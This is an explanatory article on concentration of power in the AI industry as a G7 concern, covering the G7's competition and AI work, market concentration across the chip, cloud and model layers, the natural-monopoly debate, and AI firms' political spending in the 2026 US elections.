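# Concentration of power in the AI industry as a concern of the G7

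## The G7, the AI industry and what "concentration of power" means

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum where the governments of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy with each other and the European Union. A few companies, most of them American, control the chips, data centres, models and platforms that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. G7 governments began addressing the market power of large digital companies as a competition law issue in 2019 and extended that work to AI in 2024. Since 2026, the other six countries have also had reason to treat AI companies' power as a question of dependence on the United States.

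### How the G7 works

France convened the first summit at Rambouillet in 1975, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined a year later and the European Commission in 1977. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over Crimea. The presidency rotates each year (Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026, the United States in 2027), and the country holding it sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and supplies the staff and money. According to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does G7 Do* puts the member states' share of the world economy at about 45 percent in 2025.

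G7 members adopt texts by consensus, and the texts are not legally binding. *The Group of Seven*, by the German Federal Ministry of Health, describes them as still influential because other countries and international organisations look to them. There is some evidence that members keep their promises. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts the promises made at each summit and checks a sample of them, and Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92 percent on AI, against 78 percent for all subjects. However, the AI figure is based on just four promises, none of which required a government to confront a company: to support retraining of workers, to share research, to rally partners around an international AI partnership, and to start a process of discussion.

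Consensus also means that any joint text about American technology firms needs the agreement of the American government.

The G7 works in parallel tracks, several of which matter for AI. The leaders meet once a year and can assign tasks to the other tracks. Digital ministers handle AI governance and the use of AI by businesses and public services. Finance ministers, who meet with central bank governors, get involved when technology affects growth or financial stability. At the Evian summit in June 2026, for example, leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

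Competition authorities, the agencies that police mergers, cartels and abuses by dominant firms, hold their own G7 summit. It grew out of a French initiative in 2019, according to the French authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). The European Commission and the OECD, an economic research and standards body whose members are mostly rich countries, also take part. Each authority can investigate companies and bring cases against them, but only in its own jurisdiction under national or EU law, and a G7 communiqué gives it no new powers. The meetings can help the authorities reach more similar views of the problems, so that a company faces similar questions in Bonn, Tokyo and Washington.

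### The AI stack

A chatbot is built on a series of other products, which people in the industry call the AI stack. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief on competition, divides the stack into five layers.

Hardware is the bottom layer of the AI industry. Training a model requires a vast number of simple calculations, which graphics processing units (GPUs) can run in parallel faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the GPUs that AI developers buy, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) lists all three among the firms that dominate production at this layer.

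Data centres and cloud services come next. Few developers own enough chips for their needs, so most rent processing power, usually called compute, from cloud companies such as Amazon, which run data centres full of chips.

AI companies also need data, meaning the text, images, code and recordings from which models learn. Much of it is on the public web, but some of the most useful data comes only from a company's own services, such as Google's records of what people search for and which results they choose. More users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users.

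Most of the attention goes to the model layer. A developer such as OpenAI uses compute to adjust the billions of numbers in a model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

The top layer consists of applications and the channels through which they reach people. Microsoft, for example, can add its Copilot assistant to Word and Excel, giving it to hundreds of millions of office workers who did not seek it out. This layer also includes AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods as well as answering questions.

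Companies at each layer buy from those at the layers below, and some companies work at several layers. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through its search engine and phone software. The economists Gambacorta and Shreeti write that the influence of large technology firms is expanding across the whole chain. A firm that works at several layers sells its rivals things they need to compete with it, so it can charge them more, serve them later or turn them away. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies a rival inputs or customers.

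### Power over markets, over politics and over other countries

People use "concentration of power" for three different complaints about this industry, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Competition authorities usually take "concentration of power" to mean market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing its customers. This harms customers and competitors. The OECD notes that whether a concentrated market has a competition problem depends partly on how the firms in it behave, so a large market share alone is not proof of one. Governments have two main legal tools. Competition law lets an authority challenge a merger, or act against an abuse once it has proved one. Platform laws, the best known being the EU's Digital Markets Act, set rules in advance for named large platforms and apply without proof of an offence in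 each case.

A separate worry is the influence that a few companies, or the few people who control them, can have over governments and public debate. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales to explain how this happens. Market power gives a firm money to spend on politics and a reason to spend it, because favourable rules protect its profits, which then pay for more influence. Shortly before the summit of the larger G20 group in November 2025, the leaders of South Africa, Brazil and Spain jointly complained of "too much wealth and power in the hands of a few" and warned that AI could deepen inequality (quoted in Kirton).

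Rules on lobbying, political donations, conflicts of interest and media ownership address companies' political power directly. Competition law helps only indirectly, by reducing the profits and reach that make influence possible. A company could win all its customers fairly and still have more influence over legislation than voters would like. None of the AI commitments that Kirton lists from G7 leaders' summits between 2018 and 2025 deals with companies' political influence.

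Governments outside the United States are increasingly concerned with a different kind of concentration, the power of one country over others. A state with legal authority over an irreplaceable supplier can cut foreigners off, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the chokepoint effect. On 12 June 2026, three days before the Evian summit, the American government ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend two of its frontier models, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. European and Canadian leaders were already wary of relying on American companies that had shown they were willing to yield to the White House, according to Scott (2026) in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*.

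Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers of the stack, because they lie in foreign or state hands, and that the contest over them falls to export controls and industrial policy. This overstates the difficulty of regulating foreign companies, since European authorities have fined American firms many times for what they did in Europe. But Akimitsu is right about states, because no competition authority can order Washington to lift an export ban. Governments that fear such a ban can instead pay for public compute, meaning computing power that the state owns, funds or reserves, and support domestic chip and model companies. They can also encourage open-weight models, which keep running once someone has downloaded them, or negotiate agreements on access. The aim is digital sovereignty, a state's ability to use and govern essential technology without permission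 from another state or a foreign firm.

If an American court split Amazon's cloud business into three competing American companies, customers in France might well pay less, but France would depend on the United States as much as before. Conversely, a government can build up a national champion that frees the country from foreign suppliers but faces little competition at home.

The two aims came up on consecutive days in Paris in December 2026. On 3 December the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight large European groups, among them ASML, Siemens and the French model developer Mistral AI, would work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). On 4 December the G7 competition authorities met to discuss access to the industry's inputs, a meeting covered in the Autorité de la concurrence's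 *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two leaders were asking for cooperation among large firms, which it is competition authorities' job to examine, though nothing suggests that the eight companies' plans are unlawful.

### Competition and AI on the G7 agenda since 2019

The competition track began during the French presidency of 2019, when each competition authority contributed its views and together they looked for what the Autorité de la concurrence (2019) called "the most extensive consensus among us". The head of the French authority briefed the finance ministers' deputies in February and June. The authorities adopted the result, a "Common Understanding" on competition and the digital economy, in Paris on 5 June. Finance ministers and central bank governors welcomed it at Chantilly on 18 July, according to the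 Competition Bureau Canada's *G7 competition authorities reach a common understanding of the challenges* (2019). It covered the digital economy at large and came about three years before ChatGPT.

Under the British presidency of 2021, the work moved from principles to practice. Thirteen authorities, those of the G7 and four guests, compared their methods in a compendium that the G7 competition authorities (2021) published that November. Germany's authority updated it in 2022 and Japan's in 2023. Each authority describes its own cases, laws and investigative tools. The compendium is not binding, but it shows where members differ. The G7 competition authorities' *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) names the concentration of market power in a small number of platforms as their chief concern. The notable platform laws in its overview come from the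 EU, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, and none come from the United States, where most of the largest platforms have their headquarters.

G7 leaders had taken up AI itself earlier, at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018, when they made 24 commitments on it, 21 of which dealt with risks, by Kirton's count. They added only two over the next four years. At Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, they asked ministers to organise discussions on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. These discussions, called the Hiroshima AI Process, led to guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The European Commission published the code as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) on 30 October. Digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements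 and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions. Developers should test their systems for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, watch for misuse after release, publish what each system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and label AI-generated content where they can. The remaining actions cover areas such as internal governance, security, technical standards, personal data and copyright. No action deals with prices, access or rivals. Under one action, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, which is hard to reconcile with open models.

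Participation has been modest. The OECD runs a scheme under which organisations report how they apply the code, and 25 had published reports by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The OECD introduced a simpler version of the scheme on 28 May. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use it, and the OECD's (2026) list of them includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and a preparatory school.

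At their summit in Apulia in June 2024, G7 leaders encouraged their competition authorities to monitor the AI industry and prevent harm early. The authorities responded in October by adopting a communiqué on generative AI in Rome.

A year later, digital technology appeared to dominate the leaders' agenda. At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, it accounted for 70 (47 percent) of the 148 commitments that the G7 Research Group counted. Forty-seven of these came from a statement on AI and prosperity, 21 from a statement on quantum technology and two from the chair's summary.

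The percentage exaggerates the change. By Kirton's figures, the number of digital commitments roughly doubled from the year before, from 33 to 70, while the total fell from 465 to 148. Had the total held steady, the digital share would have been about 15 percent. *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain* (Marconi, 2025) records that leaders failed to agree on a final communiqué at Kananaskis. AI and quantum were among the subjects on which they could still adopt a text. The method also gives every commitment the same weight, including "We will power AI now and into the future." None of the 47 AI commitments mentions market power. The closest are promises to help small firms get access to computing resources.

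The share of commitments on digital subjects fell again at Evian in 2026, largely because leaders adopted so many on other subjects, according to Bitter. By then the leaders had shifted their attention from how to spread the use of AI to who would have access to the best American models.

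## How concentrated each layer of the AI industry is, and why

The standard measure of concentration in competition law is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly, with a 100 percent share, scores 10,000, while a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero.

Suppose four firms sell all the umbrellas in a country, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is the sum of the squared shares, 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the leader adds sixteen times as much to the index as the smallest firm, though it sells only four times as many umbrellas. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 here. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

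American competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its concentration index is above 1,800, roughly the level of a market split equally among five or six firms. They lowered the threshold to 1,800 in 2023, from the 2,500 they had set in 2010. Mergers in highly concentrated markets get closer scrutiny, though a firm may have won its share by offering lower prices or better products. The index also depends on how broadly the market is defined. The index for umbrellas, for example, falls if raincoats are counted as competing products.

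### The figures, layer by layer

Akimitsu calculated the index for much of the AI stack, using data available in July 2026. The results are lower bounds because they leave out the squared shares of small firms that the sources group together.

| Layer or step | Largest share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by developer | not given | about 490 |
| Frontier models, by use on OpenRouter | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
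| Cloud services | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | not given |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | 92% (Taiwan) | not given |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
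| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Nvidia's 86 percent share of the market for AI chips would alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,400. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite a bank's estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. That market excludes the AI chips Google designs for itself, which are not GPUs, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that Nvidia's share has fallen.

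Nvidia's chips depend on other near-monopolies. Factories in Taiwan make 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. TSMC also does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Most of these figures are market analysts' estimates and change from quarter to quarter. ASML's share is the most certain because it has no competitors for these machines.

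Cloud services look much less concentrated. The three largest firms have 63 percent of the market, and the index of 1,410 is below the American threshold. The 63 percent is a share of revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including storage and web hosting, and excludes the chips these firms keep for their own use. Their share of the computing power that can train a frontier model may be quite different. The OECD cites 74 percent for the three largest in 2023, from a different source.

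The index of about 1,150 for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. The index leaves out people who use the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from a developer, and office workers who use the assistant that comes with their software. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably less loyal to any one developer than most customers are.

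Spending data from the end of 2023 showed a much more concentrated market. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI then had 39 percent of the generative AI market, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those three shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,470. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the index to about 4,810. The market has changed greatly since then, but an index based on spending could still be much higher today than one based on OpenRouter's traffic.

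The index of 490 by developer is based on the research group Epoch AI's count of frontier models released in 2025. About twenty developers releasing the same number of models each would give the same index. Each model counts once, however many users it has, so the index indicates how many organisations can build such models but little about which of them have the customers.

Akimitsu's main contrast comes from grouping the same models by their developers' country. The index then rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, roughly the value that two countries with equal shares would produce. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample, and American organisations released 68.

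The direction of this change is clearer than its size, because the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would give exactly 5,539, and moving just two models from the leader to the runner-up would cut it to about 4,930. The counts for 2025, the last full year, imply an index of a little over 4,000. Usage on OpenRouter supports the same direction. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 and American developers 33 percent, which gives an index of about 5,450. A buyer in Rome or Ottawa can therefore choose among a dozen suppliers, but nearly all of them are under American or Chinese jurisdiction.

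China dominates the bottom of the stack. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Running out of gallium would stop chipmakers' production, but a higher price would hardly matter to them because gallium is a small part of a chip's cost. If it made up 0.1 percent, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1 percent.

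China processes 93 percent of the world's graphite but has 32 percent of the reserves, so geology explains little of this concentration. Other countries could build their own processing plants, though it would take years.

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on models, the industry's least concentrated layer. This is true of current market shares, but a concentration index describes a market on only one date. Competition authorities worry about models largely because their economics may make the market more concentrated over time.

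### Why large firms have an advantage

The best-known analysis of those economics has two versions, which reach different conclusions about the state of the market. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek found that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. In the November 2024 revision, Korinek and Vipra described "fierce competition", with 16 laboratories having overtaken the original GPT-4. They now treated concentration as a future risk, but kept most of the underlying mechanisms from the first version.

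The most important cause of concentration among model developers is the cost of training. A developer pays it once, however many questions the model then answers, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of answers rises. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs a further 0.1 cents to produce. A firm that gives 100 billion answers has an average cost of 1.1 cents per answer, while one that gives a trillion has an average cost of 0.2 cents. The larger firm can make a profit at prices that would cause the smaller one to lose money.

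Training costs have also risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over 15 years, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra took $130 million worth of compute in 2023. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

A general-purpose model also brings economies of scope, meaning that it costs less to make several products together than separately. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, so its developer can recover the training cost from many industries. A company that sells only a medical assistant would have to recover the cost of training its own model entirely from hospitals. Adapting another developer's model with its own data is much cheaper, but the company then depends on that developer.

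Data may help the leaders too, though economists disagree about how much. Websites are increasingly blocking AI developers from collecting their content, which makes the large platforms' own data more valuable. By early 2024, 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Korinek and Vipra consider the data that a model's users generate a real but minor source of improvement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, call user data nearly irrelevant because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. This requires good problems and simulated environments, along with the compute to run them. The argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but weaker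 for tasks such as giving advice, where users' reactions may be the best available test.

Another kind of feedback may matter more. AI models help write the software that produces the next models, so a laboratory with a better model can progress faster than its rivals. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, AI generated just over a quarter of Google's new code. They point out that the leader pulls away only if further progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, they write, a model that improves itself without human help could give its owner a large monopoly.

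Shortages favour firms that can pay in advance. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. In the United States, the wait to connect a new power plant to the grid is about five years, up from less than two in 2008. Data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12 percent in 2028. Skilled people are also scarce, and they prefer employers with plenty of compute. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

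Switching costs can then help a firm keep its customers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how a company adapts its data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier's products until leaving becomes expensive. For individuals, a flat monthly fee is a reason not to pay for two chatbots. The OECD expects switching costs to rise as AI agents become more embedded in companies' computer systems. For now, a software developer who uses OpenRouter can change models with little effort, so the difficulty of switching depends heavily on the type of customer.

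Korinek and Vipra fear that these forces could make the market tip, as the markets for many digital platforms did after 2000. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few that could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, while a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when somebody else signs up.

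### What concentration could do to prices, innovation and wages

A monopolist restricts supply and raises its price, and Vipra and Korinek expect a dominant model developer to do the same. The result can be worse when several layers each have a monopolist, as the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950. Suppose production costs nothing, and customers would take 100 units for free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A single firm that owned every layer would earn most by charging $50 and selling 50 units. If one company makes the chips and another the models, the chipmaker does best to charge the developer $50 per unit, and the developer then does best to charge customers $75. Sales fall to 25 units, the price is 50% higher, and the two firms together earn less than the single firm would.

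A merger between a chipmaker and a model developer can lower prices, as Korinek and Vipra recognise, but it also gives the merged firm a reason to withhold its chips from other developers. Fewer independent developers would mean fewer approaches to the technology, which could slow innovation. Large cloud providers' investments in AI developers raise the same concern even without a merger.

The effect on wages is harder to establish. AI that makes workers more productive could lead to higher pay, lower prices, shorter hours or higher profits. Marciniak argues that more of the gains go to profits when firms have market power, because a firm with few rivals has less need to pass its savings on. Smaller firms that license AI from a dominant supplier could also see their margins shrink. This is an inference from general economics. Marciniak's article reviews other research and does not estimate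 the size of the effect.

Heavy reliance on one supplier also creates a single point of failure. If banks, hospitals and ministries all use the same model, a flaw in it affects all of them at once. Marciniak notes that having several models to choose from helps less than it seems to when they run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. Studies of natural disasters cited by Akimitsu support this worry. They found that damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake spread to firms both up and down the supply chain, and that when a disaster hit a supplier, its customers suffered most if the input was specialised and hard to replace. Extreme ultraviolet machines are such an input, and are among the hardest products in the world to replace.

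### The evidence of competition

The price of using an AI model of a given quality has so far fallen steeply. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models dropped by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers in its data grew from 9 to 47. The index measures prices per token, which is a fragment of a word and the unit in which developers charge. AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a company's bill may rise even as the price falls.

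Competition among the leading model developers is also close. The OECD counts the developers that offer the best performance available at a given price, and that number rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. A model typically keeps its place for only a few months. The measure includes cheap models, so the eight developers' models are not necessarily equally capable. But the gaps among the most capable models have also been small. In November 2024, users comparing anonymous answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred the leader's about 55 percent of the time.

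Goldstein and Salib put most weight on imitation. They say open-weight developers regularly release, at a fraction of the cost, models that would have led the field six months earlier. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model.

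They give two reasons to expect this to continue. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to $125 million in two years. Performance also improves slowly as developers add computing power, so a rival that spends a tenth as much is only a little behind.

A small gap can still matter commercially, particularly for agents. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without error 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 13 percent.

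Easy copying does not guarantee an open market either. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, who study the economics of innovation, distinguish between whether a firm can keep its knowledge to itself and whether rivals can get the other things they need to compete, such as specialised infrastructure. They expect tight control over these "complementary assets" to produce a concentrated market. DeepSeek could learn from American research, but a developer still needs chips to serve millions of customers. The success of xAI also fits this view. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and it ranked among the top three developers 17 months later, which showed that a newcomer could reach the frontier if it had billions of dollars.

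Some concentration may be useful. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from success. On this view, it is close to ideal for a few leading firms to profit from each advance for a few months, as long as imitators keep catching up.

### Whether the model layer is a natural monopoly

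In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. A second set of water pipes in the same street would add to costs with little benefit. Economists call such costs subadditive, which means that however output is split into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, producing it all in one firm costs less than producing the two parts separately: *C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

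Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate that in 2025 OpenAI spent perhaps $1 billion training GPT-5 and about $5 billion running its models, and earned more than $13 billion in revenue. On these figures, one firm would have costs of $6 billion, while two firms that each trained such a model and split the customers would have combined costs of $7 billion. This looks like a natural monopoly in the strict sense, because one firm could serve the market at a lower total cost than two. That could change if one firm ran short of chips or electricity and had to pay more for each extra unit, since a second firm might then be able to expand more cheaply.

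Goldstein and Salib reject the label because the duplicated cost is small compared with the market. Their argument is really about how many firms can survive, but that question is more useful to a competition authority. By their figures, revenue exceeds running costs by $8 billion, which would pay for eight training runs of $1 billion each if prices held up.

That is probably too optimistic. Frontier developers were losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, and Goldstein and Salib attributed the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. If a developer has to repeat that investment every year to stay at the frontier, it is a fixed cost, just like training.

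The number of firms that can survive also changes over time. If training costs tripled every year while the surplus available to pay for them doubled, a market with room for eight developers would have room for only two after three years. If the surplus grew faster than the costs, the market would have room for more. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear in 2024 which would grow faster.

Costs are only part of the test for a natural monopoly. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, of the American research organisation RAND, set out a fuller procedure in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). They start from general criteria, adapt them to the way developers produce foundation models, and apply them to the market at the time. Goldstein and Salib note that the study predates both DeepSeek's breakthrough and the move to reinforcement learning, so the last step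 needs repeating.

As of 2026, the evidence on whether AI development is a natural monopoly is mixed. High training costs, low running costs and economies of scope all point towards one. But dozens of developers have entered the market, and customers do not treat their products as identical. Some prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both. The technology is also changing too fast for an early investment to protect a firm for long. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months.

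Concentration also depends on how close models are to the frontier. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, and the OECD's figures support this. At the frontier, the evidence fits a small group of rivals better than a single surviving company. How small the group becomes will depend partly on how much more customers will pay for the best model than for one that is six months old.

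If one developer could serve the whole market most cheaply, breaking it up would raise costs. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating such firms somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and access. Goldstein and Salib object that a regulator would then have to judge which technical approach deserved support, when even leading researchers disagree. They would leave the model market alone for now. They agree that the chip and cloud markets are more concentrated than the model market, but take no position on whether those markets will stay concentrated.

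## The argument that concentrated AI is a political danger

Critics of the AI industry make four arguments about its political power: that governments will come to depend on AI companies and defer to them, that the companies that make the main AI assistants will shape what people read and decide, that a small group could use AI to seize power, and that citizens will lose influence once states and employers no longer need their work.

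American election records already show much of what AI companies and their investors spend on politics, and anyone can read the terms on which a company grants access to its models. The coup and the loss of citizens' influence, however, are forecasts, and both assume that AI will replace people in much of the work of armies, ministries and businesses.

### Companies' hold over governments

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, compares AI companies to the British East India Company in a Bloomberg column that also appeared in ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The East India Company received its charter in 1600 and eventually collected taxes, minted coins, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its pay. The historian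 William Dalrymple draws the same parallel in an essay that DT Next reprinted.

Mukunda's argument starts from governments' need for what the companies sell. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, which put it in open conflict with the Defense Department. A supplier that can refuse the American military has some leverage, but so does the government, which made Anthropic shut off two of its best models in June 2026.

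The argument also depends on companies being able to turn money into influence over politicians, and the American elections of 2026 offer some evidence on that. AI companies and their investors spent mainly through super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of these groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), though Anthropic is itself a large donor. The two main networks had opposing aims. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before two of Leading the Future's races had results.

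| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, at federal level | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

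The networks clashed most visibly in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-sponsored a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (WYSU, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and that groups favouring regulation spent $19 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and told both companies in a victory speech that they would have no say in Lasher's votes.

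This is poor evidence that AI money decides elections. More than twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him. Lasher was also the favourite, and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

The November results do not show much electoral power either. Of the twelve competitive races that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had entered and that had results by the next morning, the PACs' side lost nine, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Leading the Future's record of 41 winners looks far better mainly because many of its candidates held safe seats. The two AI networks had largely withdrawn from close contests by then. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis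 by The Intercept that HR NEWS (2026) summarises in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

Mukunda's stronger claim is that the industry does not have to win, because every politician now knows that it will spend millions against someone it dislikes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, similarly told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Deterrence is hard to observe because there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to write, but the evidence visible by late 2026 points against it. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws, won seats in the House of Representatives. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes senior Democrats who promise to investigate the industry now that their party has won Congress.

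Campaign money can also buy access to candidates who would have won anyway. In the Scripps News report *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance reform, said the spending would pay off once the new Congress took office. If he is right, the effect should appear in members' votes on AI bills from 2027.

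The East India Company was a ruler because it had its own army, courts and tax revenue. AI companies have none of these, so the comparison does not hold on this point. They also have rivals, some of whom paid for the other side's advertisements in New York. But rivalry is only a partial check, because the two networks disagree about regulation while both promote AI and rely largely on money from the technology industry. Neither has much reason to oppose a policy that would suit the whole industry, such as cheap electricity for data centres.

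States also keep the power to tax, prosecute and nationalise companies. Britain nationalised the East India Company and took over its army and lands after the Indian rebellion of 1857. That was more than 90 years after the company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it raised during a famine that killed at least a million people. Common Dreams reports Dalrymple's view that governments still have the tools to break up corporate power but lack the nerve to use them. The history supports a modest version of the argument, that a state can regain control of a company but may do so decades too late for the people the company has harmed.

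### Influence over what people read, decide and study

An AI assistant asked about a tax proposal gives one answer, while a search engine might list ten pages to choose from. The assistant's developer strongly influences which sources it draws on, which subjects it avoids and when it declines to reply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may come to rely on AI for news, analysis and entertainment, which would leave them less able to steer their own culture.

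Marciniak calls this kind of control "private governance", meaning that a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. A firm's terms of service can determine what research a customer may do with a model, how long the firm keeps the customer's data and when it may suspend an account. These terms are legally private contracts, but they work much like public rules for someone who has to use the service.

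Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Many ordinary complaints don't meet all four conditions. For example, a student whose chatbot refuses to answer a question can open a different one within a minute. But a welfare office that has built its claims system around one model would find it much harder to switch, and the people whose claims it decides have no way to switch.

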